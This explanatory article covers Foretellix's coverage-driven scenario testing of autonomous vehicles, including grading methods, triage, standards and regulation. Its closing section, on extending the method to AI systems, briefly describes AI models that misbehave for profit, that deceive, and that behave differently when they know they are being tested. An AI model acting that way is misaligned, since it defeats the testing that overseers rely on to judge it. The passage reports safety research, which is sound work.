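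Hollander doesn't explain why the bucket for fast overtaking on the right is empty in his invented numbers, but there are several plausible causes. The map might allow overtaking on the right only on slow streets. A constraint might keep cars below 70 km/h wherever they can pass on the right. Or the AV might be the one overtaking, and not pass on the right at that speed. If another car is overtaking, the team controls both its side and its speed, and can request 50 fast overtakings on the right. If the AV is overtaking, the team can only set up conditions that favor that maneuver. An AV that never passes this way may be driving well, in which case the empty bucket should perhaps not count against the team.

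### Computing a coverage grade

The coverage grade summarizes such counts in a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the plan has only three buckets: overtaking on the right, overtaking at 70 to 80 km/h, and both together. Each has a target of 50 hits. The first two have reached it and score 1, and the third scores 0. With equal weights, the grade is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. If the team decides the combination matters twice as much as either of the others, the grade becomes (1 + 1 + 2 × 0) / 4, or 0.5.

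Foretellix's *Analyzing metrics*, part of the manual for its analysis program Foretify Manager, gives three ways to calculate the grade. One averages the grades at each level of the plan. Another divides the number of full buckets by the number of all buckets. The third gives credit for partly filled buckets but ignores hits beyond the target. All three give 0.67 here; in the third, 100 of the 150 required hits count. None of them includes bucket weights, so the 0.5 is based on Hollander's more general description.

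The methods can give very different grades on a larger plan. If one section has two buckets, both full, and another has 98, all empty, averaging the two sections' grades gives 0.5, while dividing the number of full buckets by the total gives 0.02. Anyone who reads a coverage grade therefore needs to know how the team calculated it.

They also need to know the targets. The default target in Foretify Manager is one hit, and users can change targets without running new tests. Users can also exclude parts of the plan, which raises the grade if those parts were poorly covered. It makes sense to exclude impossible situations, but a team in a hurry could also exclude possible ones that are inconvenient.

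Foretify Manager can also find the smallest set of runs that would achieve the same grade, to save computing time. In the overtaking example, 50 runs with overtaking on the right and 50 at high speed would be enough. The other 1,900 runs don't raise the grade, although any of them might have exposed a fault.

### Measuring recorded drives

The program can apply the same measurements to recordings of real drives. Foretellix's procedure converts each recording into a list of objects and their movements, removes errors such as objects that appear and vanish, and searches the result for scenarios. One of Foretellix's examples shows how often the AV followed another vehicle at each combination of speeds in thousands of highway recordings. In the most common combination, with 190 cases, both vehicles were moving at less than 5 mph. At speeds above 30 mph, few combinations had more than 15 cases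 and many had none. So a team with thousands of highway recordings could have little evidence about following another car at highway speed.

If the AV braked for a ghost object, cleaning the ghost out of the recording also removes the reason for the braking. If the object list comes from the AV's own sensors, it will omit any pedestrian the AV failed to detect.

### When is 0.7 seconds too close?

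Coverage grades don't depend on how well the AV drove. A team could reach a coverage grade of 1 with a car that crashed in every run. Hollander therefore measures performance separately, starting from raw values such as the hardest braking or the shortest time-to-collision. Time-to-collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction.

In Hollander's example, the shortest time-to-collision in 2,000 runs is 0.7 seconds, and it occurs in 50 of them. Whether those 50 runs reveal a fault depends on the situation. Suppose another car swerves in 3.5 meters ahead of the AV while driving 5 meters per second slower. The time-to-collision is 0.7 seconds before the AV can do anything. To keep it from falling further by braking alone, the AV would have to brake immediately at about 7 meters per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road. An AV that manages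 this has done very well. The same 0.7 seconds would be alarming if the AV were approaching a parked truck in plain sight.

A grading formula converts the raw measurement into a performance grade from 0 to 1 that takes the situation into account. Hollander doesn't provide a formula, but a simple one might divide the AV's shortest time-to-collision by the best a very good driver could have achieved. For the swerving car, this gives 0.7 / 0.7 = 1. If a very good driver would have kept at least 2 seconds from the parked truck, the AV's grade there is 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, only the parked-truck run would produce an error message for an engineer to investigate.

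The hard part is knowing what a good driver could have done. Hollander mentions programs that try to work out whether a dangerous situation was avoidable, and calls evaluating performance "really hard". A scoring formula may also have to weigh safety against comfort and traffic law, and the balance can differ between countries. If a team combines everything into one grade, good scores for comfort and obeying the law could partly hide a dangerous moment.

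Teams can change the threshold to suit their needs. A developer checking a small software change may want to see any deterioration, while a team with 10,000 failed runs a night may want to see only the worst. (Hollander writes that this team should raise its threshold, but since grades below the threshold count as errors, the team would have to lower it.) A drop in the number of errors is therefore a sign of improvement only if the formula and threshold have stayed the same.

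Some faults don't show up in any single run. In the 2025 slides, Hollander gives the example of near-collisions per kilometer rising 30% in a week. He calls such faults tradeoff bugs, because an AV driving among people will sometimes be involved in bad events and the aim is to minimize the overall risk. Detecting them takes a lot of data. An increase from 10 near-collisions to 13 over the same distance could easily be due to chance, while an increase from 1,000 to 1,300 almost certainly couldn't.

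### Sorting the failures

If a team runs 100,000 simulations over a weekend and 1% fail, engineers have 1,000 failures to investigate, many of which probably have the same cause. Hollander describes how chip companies use software to group failures that look alike. The software may then rerun the shortest example from each group while recording much more detail, and engineers start the week with those examples. This works only if the failure happens again in the rerun, which is one reason Hollander cares so much about repeatability.

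AV teams do something similar, which they call triage. The 2025 slides describe rules that sort failures into groups and assign each group a severity and a person to handle it. Engineers improve the rules as they learn more, and the next day's sorting starts with the latest version. Some problems take weeks to fix, so the rules also have to keep known failures from hiding new ones. Foretellix says Foretify Manager also lets users request figures such as the collision rate in cut-ins above 90 km/h and compare them over time.

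Failures that look alike can have different causes. Two cars may hit a pedestrian at a crossing, one because its camera missed the pedestrian and the other because its planner predicted that the pedestrian would stop. If an engineer groups these failures together, examines only one and closes the whole group, the other fault remains. Rerunning every failure in the group after a repair would catch many such mistakes.

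### Deciding what to change

A team can change the tests, the plan or the car in response to the results. Hollander says the aim is to reduce risk as much as possible each week with the people and computers available. The largest coverage hole may therefore not be the most urgent. In the 2025 slides, he suggests giving junctions more weight in the plan if a large share of the bugs turn up there. If a bug exposes an area that nobody had considered, the team writes a new scenario. A company that plans to expand to Japan adds driving on the left.

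Developers increasingly fix an AV's driving by retraining it. If it handles cut-ins badly, they can collect more examples of cut-ins and use coverage to choose among them. Hollander wants the examples to include day and night, straight and curved roads, and fast and slow traffic. Those three conditions alone give eight combinations, and 10,000 examples from sunny, straight highways would miss most of them. The examples should show good driving if the system learns by imitation, but bad driving is also useful if it learns from rewards and penalties.

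An AV trained and tested on the same scenarios may learn to handle the particular kind of cut-in they produce and still fail at others. New random values help a little, but they come from the same scenario description. A team that wants a fair test should keep some scenarios, and preferably some real recordings, out of training.

### When to stop testing

The coverage grade measures how close a team has come to the targets it set itself, with 1 meaning that it has reached them. Hollander doesn't offer the grade as an estimate of accident risk. He writes that safety specialists would like a single number for the remaining risk, such as miles per accident, but that this is very hard to produce. In the overtaking example, doubling one weight reduced the grade from 0.67 to 0.5, although nothing about the car had changed.

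In a July 2026 post for Foretellix, Hollander warns that when discoveries of new bugs level off despite sustained and creative testing, there are at least two possible explanations. The remaining risk may be acceptable, or the testing may keep running variations of situations the car already handles while missing others. A team that found 40 new bugs in the first month, 15 in the second and 2 in the third could be in either position, so the decline alone is not enough reason to stop testing.

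He suggests a technique for investigating AI systems more generally that could help tell these apart. The team tests an earlier version of the software with new scenarios and new checks. If the new tests find serious faults that the original tests missed, the low count for the current version deserves less trust. If they find nothing new, the low count is more believable, although both sets of tests may have missed the same faults.

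## How standards bodies, regulators, companies and critics responded

A developer can choose its own coverage targets and decide when to stop testing. A regulator checking that decision has to know exactly what the developer counts as a cut-in or an overtaking, and so does a carmaker comparing two suppliers. Hollander wanted a scenario language they could all share, and Foretellix offered its own language as the starting point for a public standard.

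### From M-SDL to OpenSCENARIO DSL

The car industry already had a format called OpenSCENARIO for describing concrete scenarios in XML, a text format for structured data. Vires, a German simulation company, created it and later donated it to ASAM. About 130 people attended ASAM's first workshop on the format in November 2018. According to Foretellix, speakers from Daimler and BMW asked for a higher-level language. Hollander, who also spoke, sensed a rough consensus that abstract scenarios needed a proper programming language, and that software could still generate concrete XML scenarios from it.

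Foretellix published the specification of the scenario language it was developing, M-SDL (Measurable Scenario Description Language). Berman (2020) reported in *Delivering Self-driving Definitions* that hundreds of engineers had downloaded the 120-page document and that Volkswagen was using the language in a pilot project. Soon afterwards, Foretellix (2020) announced that ASAM's concept document for OpenSCENARIO 2.0 used M-SDL for all its examples of a scenario language. The concept document also adopted Hollander's idea that the same description should both produce a situation and recognize it. Gil Amid, one of Foretellix's founders, led the concept project.

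Others also shaped the standard. ASAM, which had around 300 member organizations, expected many companies to contribute to the final version. Bartocci and colleagues trace the levels of detail, from functional to concrete scenarios, to Pegasus, the German project whose methods Hollander had criticized.

ASAM released OpenSCENARIO 2.0 in 2022 and later renamed it OpenSCENARIO DSL. The older format continues as OpenSCENARIO XML, and it is hard to tell how many teams use each. Download figures are a poor guide to use, since many of the engineers who downloaded M-SDL may only have read it. XML has probably been easier to adopt because CARLA, a free driving simulator, can run it, whereas DSL seems to have had no open-source test generator until 2026. A team that only wants to replay fixed tests may not need DSL at all.

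ISO has also taken up part of the method. Foretellix's *Making Sense of the Standards in AV* reports that annexes to two ISO standards refer to constrained-random generation. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, and ISO 34502 covers scenario-based safety evaluation on limited-access highways. Carmakers do not have to follow either standard unless an authority makes it mandatory.

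### Hollander's proposal to regulators

In his report on the 2018 workshop, Hollander discussed how regulators should approve AVs. Some people thought 50 to 100 fixed track tests would be enough, while others wanted developers to show regulators their whole verification effort. Hollander preferred the second. He thought a regulator might require perhaps 100 track tests and 10,000 simulated ones, but should also see the coverage from the billion or so scenario runs that proper verification needed. It could audit the verification plan and coverage reports, and inspect randomly chosen runs. He warned readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously.

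Hollander mentions that Waymo was running about 20,000 simulations at any given time. If each run takes a minute, Waymo could complete a billion runs in about 35 days at that scale.

Hollander objects to a small set of fixed tests because it misses rare situations and developers may tune their cars to pass it. Giving every AV exactly the same test is also hard, which is partly why he wanted a standard way to recognize and measure each situation. Each AV would still meet a slightly different version of a situation, so regulators could compare two AVs only over many runs.

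Inspecting random runs would catch frequent mistakes much better than rare ones. Suppose the checking program wrongly passes 1% of all runs, perhaps because it overlooks near-misses with cyclists. A regulator who inspects 300 random runs has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that was wrongly passed. But if the program wrongly passes one run in a million, the chance falls to 0.03%, even though a billion runs would contain about a thousand such mistakes. To find those, the regulator would have to select runs deliberately, for example by asking for the closest encounters with cyclists.

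Hollander put all this testing under a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. He admitted that an impatient tester might take it for a fancy name for the verification plan, and explained the difference with the example of a camera that a mechanic has remounted slightly crooked. Tests can show that the AV copes with a small error in the camera's position, but not that the garage will keep the error small, so the safety case also has to cover the maintenance contract and the garage's procedures.

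### What the current rules require

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve each vehicle type before it goes on sale, including Japan and much of Europe. A companion version is for countries such as the United States and China, which write the rules into their own law.

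The rules resemble Hollander's audit much more than a short list of fixed tests. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the companion version, requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to write a safety case. They must also run a safety management system, an organized way of handling risks within the company, and monitor their vehicles after they go on sale. Hollander's 2018 proposal covered approval before sale and had no equivalent of this monitoring, which can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test.

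Foretellix calls coverage "a central requirement" of Regulation 185. The company says the regulation requires manufacturers to combine their coverage from simulation, track and road, and to explain the measures and targets they used to judge it sufficient. It also says it introduced these ideas to the UN forum in early 2020 and was an influential member of the team that wrote the regulation. These claims about its role are plausible, but Foretellix is the only source for them.

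Official documents confirm that coverage matters, though perhaps less than Foretellix suggests. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes an explanation of one paragraph of the rules, under which manufacturers could evaluate coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario, compliance with traffic rules, and the dependencies between these. A footnote adds that no single item can document coverage robustly. However, in the session reports that accompany UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

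How much coverage is enough will depend on how authorities apply the rules. A workshop on this first met only on October 15, 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so it is too early to know whether regulators will inspect individual runs as Hollander suggested.

The European Union already had its own rules, Regulation 2022/1426. They give manufacturers and authorities parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, including those from simulation.

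### The lane-keeping package and formal safety rules

Foretellix had already released a package of scenarios and checks for UN Regulation 157, which is older and narrower. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which drive the car within its lane on a highway while a human stays ready to take over. The package generates many variations of the required situations and reports which ones occurred. Foretellix demonstrated it with Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology, but published no figures on how the tested system performed.

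Foretellix also offered a larger ALKS package that went beyond the regulation to cover other maneuvers, varied road conditions and obstacles such as parked vehicles. In effect, the company was telling customers that a system could comply and still have faults worth looking for.

The system in the demonstration used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Mobileye published in 2017. One rule gives the minimum safe distance behind another car, assuming that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 meters per second (90 km/h). The rear car takes one second to react, accelerates at 2 meters per second squared during that second and then brakes at 4. It covers 26 meters before braking and about 91 while braking. If the front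 car brakes at 8, it stops after about 39 meters. The safe distance is 26 + 91 − 39, or about 78 meters.

Advocates of formal rules can prove that a car that always keeps this distance won't hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. No number of tests can show this. The safe distance depends heavily on those assumptions, and drops to 65 meters if the front car can brake at no more than 6 meters per second squared. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about other road users. A proof also can't help if the AV's camera fails to detect the car in front.

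Formal rules and scenario tests work well together. A rule gives testers a clear limit to check, which they often lack otherwise, and the tests can show whether the real software stays within it.

### What companies say they do with Foretify

Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, uses Foretellix's package for highway trucking to generate simulated tests and analyze the results. A Torc executive describes Foretify as an addition to the company's existing tools. The announcement says Foretify has dramatically reduced development costs, but gives no figure.

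Mazda uses Foretify with simulation software from MathWorks. According to MathWorks (2025), Mazda's engineers turn recordings of real drives into simulated scenarios, vary them and look for gaps in coverage. Yasuhide Yano, a manager at Mazda, says the tools make "efficient and exhaustive verification" possible. Hollander would probably object to "exhaustive", since he holds that verification is never complete.

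Foretellix has also connected Foretify to three NVIDIA products, mainly to make simulated sensor data more realistic. It says Omniverse and the related tools supply detailed camera, lidar and radar simulation. NuRec turns a recorded drive into a 3D scene that engineers can edit, and Cosmos can change the scenery. Foretify can then add different traffic to the same street. This could help with end-to-end driving systems, which need realistic sensor data, but Foretellix offers no measurements of how closely the results match real sensors. According to the company, only a minority of traditional carmakers use sensor simulation for more than research.

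These announcements are good evidence that large companies find Foretify worth using, but weak evidence that it makes cars safer, because none of them includes data on how many faults it found, how many of those another method would have missed, or whether crashes became rarer. A fair comparison would be relatively simple to design. Two teams could test the same driving software with the same computing budget and number of engineers, one using coverage-driven tests and the other its usual methods, and then count the distinct serious faults each found. Someone outside both teams could plant some faults beforehand, so that the number of planted faults each team missed would also be known.

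### An open-source alternative

Researchers have measured one part of the process, which is generating simulations from abstract scenarios. RoadLogic, the program by Bartocci and colleagues, divides the road into cells one meter long and one lane wide. A solver looks for a sequence of moves across these cells that satisfies the scenario. Motion-planning software then turns the moves into realistic driving.

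Bartocci and colleagues tried it on seven scenarios, including following, overtaking and avoiding a parked car. They generated ten simulations of each, and all 70 matched the scenario text. But many were nearly the same, because the solver usually made a new plan by changing only the last step of the old one. The researchers measured the similarity of two simulations by dividing the number of cells that cars used in both by the number used in either. If two simulations use 200 cells each and share 150, for example, their similarity is 150 / 250, or 0.6.

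In a second experiment, the researchers chose values such as the starting distances at random before running the solver, and tried to generate 50 simulations of each scenario. The results varied much more, but some didn't match the scenario and some attempts ran out of time, especially for an overtaking scenario in which the slower car had to stay in its lane. RoadLogic handles only part of OpenSCENARIO DSL. The experiments tested whether it could produce the requested situations, and didn't compare how many driving faults different methods would find.

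### Objections to scenario testing

Coverage measures only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Philip Koopman, an AV safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a related problem in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He was writing about AV development in general, not about Hollander, and argued that finding and fixing failures one by one may never make a car safe enough if the road holds a huge number of very rare surprises.

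In an invented example, one car has 100 dangerous weaknesses that each cause trouble once in a million miles, and another has 100,000 that each cause trouble once in a billion miles. Both cars get into trouble once every 10,000 miles on average. Fixing 50 weaknesses halves the first car's rate but reduces the second car's rate by only 0.05%.

Hollander's best reply, in *Coverage-driven alignment*, is that a team should vary the details of a failure to see how far the problem extends, and then retrain the system on that whole area, not just on the example it found. This works if many rare failures have something in common, such as low sun, but not if each has its own cause. He also recommends looking through accident databases for ideas, and varying conditions at random even when nobody is counting them. Varying the sun's position in a simulator may expose a glare problem that isn't in the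 plan, but only if the simulator models glare. Koopman advised that AVs should also be able to detect when they have met something unfamiliar, so that they can stay safe without having trained for it.

Scenario testing also takes a lot of work. Hollander accepts that checks are difficult to write, partly because driving rules have exceptions. He reduces the number of combinations to test by starting with pairs. Ten conditions with five values each produce almost 9.8 million full combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values. The team still has to write the checks. Ready-made packages can help, but a company with an unusual vehicle or driving policy will have to adapt them.

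Customers may also worry about depending on one supplier. Berman reported in 2020 that Foretellix charged for Foretify either by the number of developers or by simulation time. Charging by simulation time could make the method expensive, since it calls for enormous numbers of runs. The public language gives customers some protection because other tools can read the scenarios they own. But two tools may generate quite different tests from the same text, and a customer's plans and checks may rely on features that only Foretify has. A cautious team could occasionally run some of its scenarios in a second tool and compare the coverage.

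### The extension to general AI systems

Since 2025, Hollander has proposed using the method for AI systems in general. Hollander (2025) suggested asking a future highly capable AI to build and verify a limited machine for each task, with humans deciding whether to use it. In 2026 he proposed mapping situations where an AI model might misbehave, such as when a business assistant could increase profits by misbehaving, and using the map for training and testing. According to Foretellix, the method's main limit is that it stops working when a system adapts strategically to being tested. A reader of Foretellix's post on the forum LessWrong objected that, for such a system, the only difference that matters is whether it is being tested. Hollander agreed that testing its behavior wouldn't be enough, but hoped that tests of earlier versions might catch the deception while it was still forming. Another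 reader doubted that the method would add much if developers succeeded in giving an AI good character. Hollander replied that they would still need to find out where that character had failed to carry over. Yuxin Zhang, who works on vehicle safety, welcomed the proposal and translated it into Chinese.
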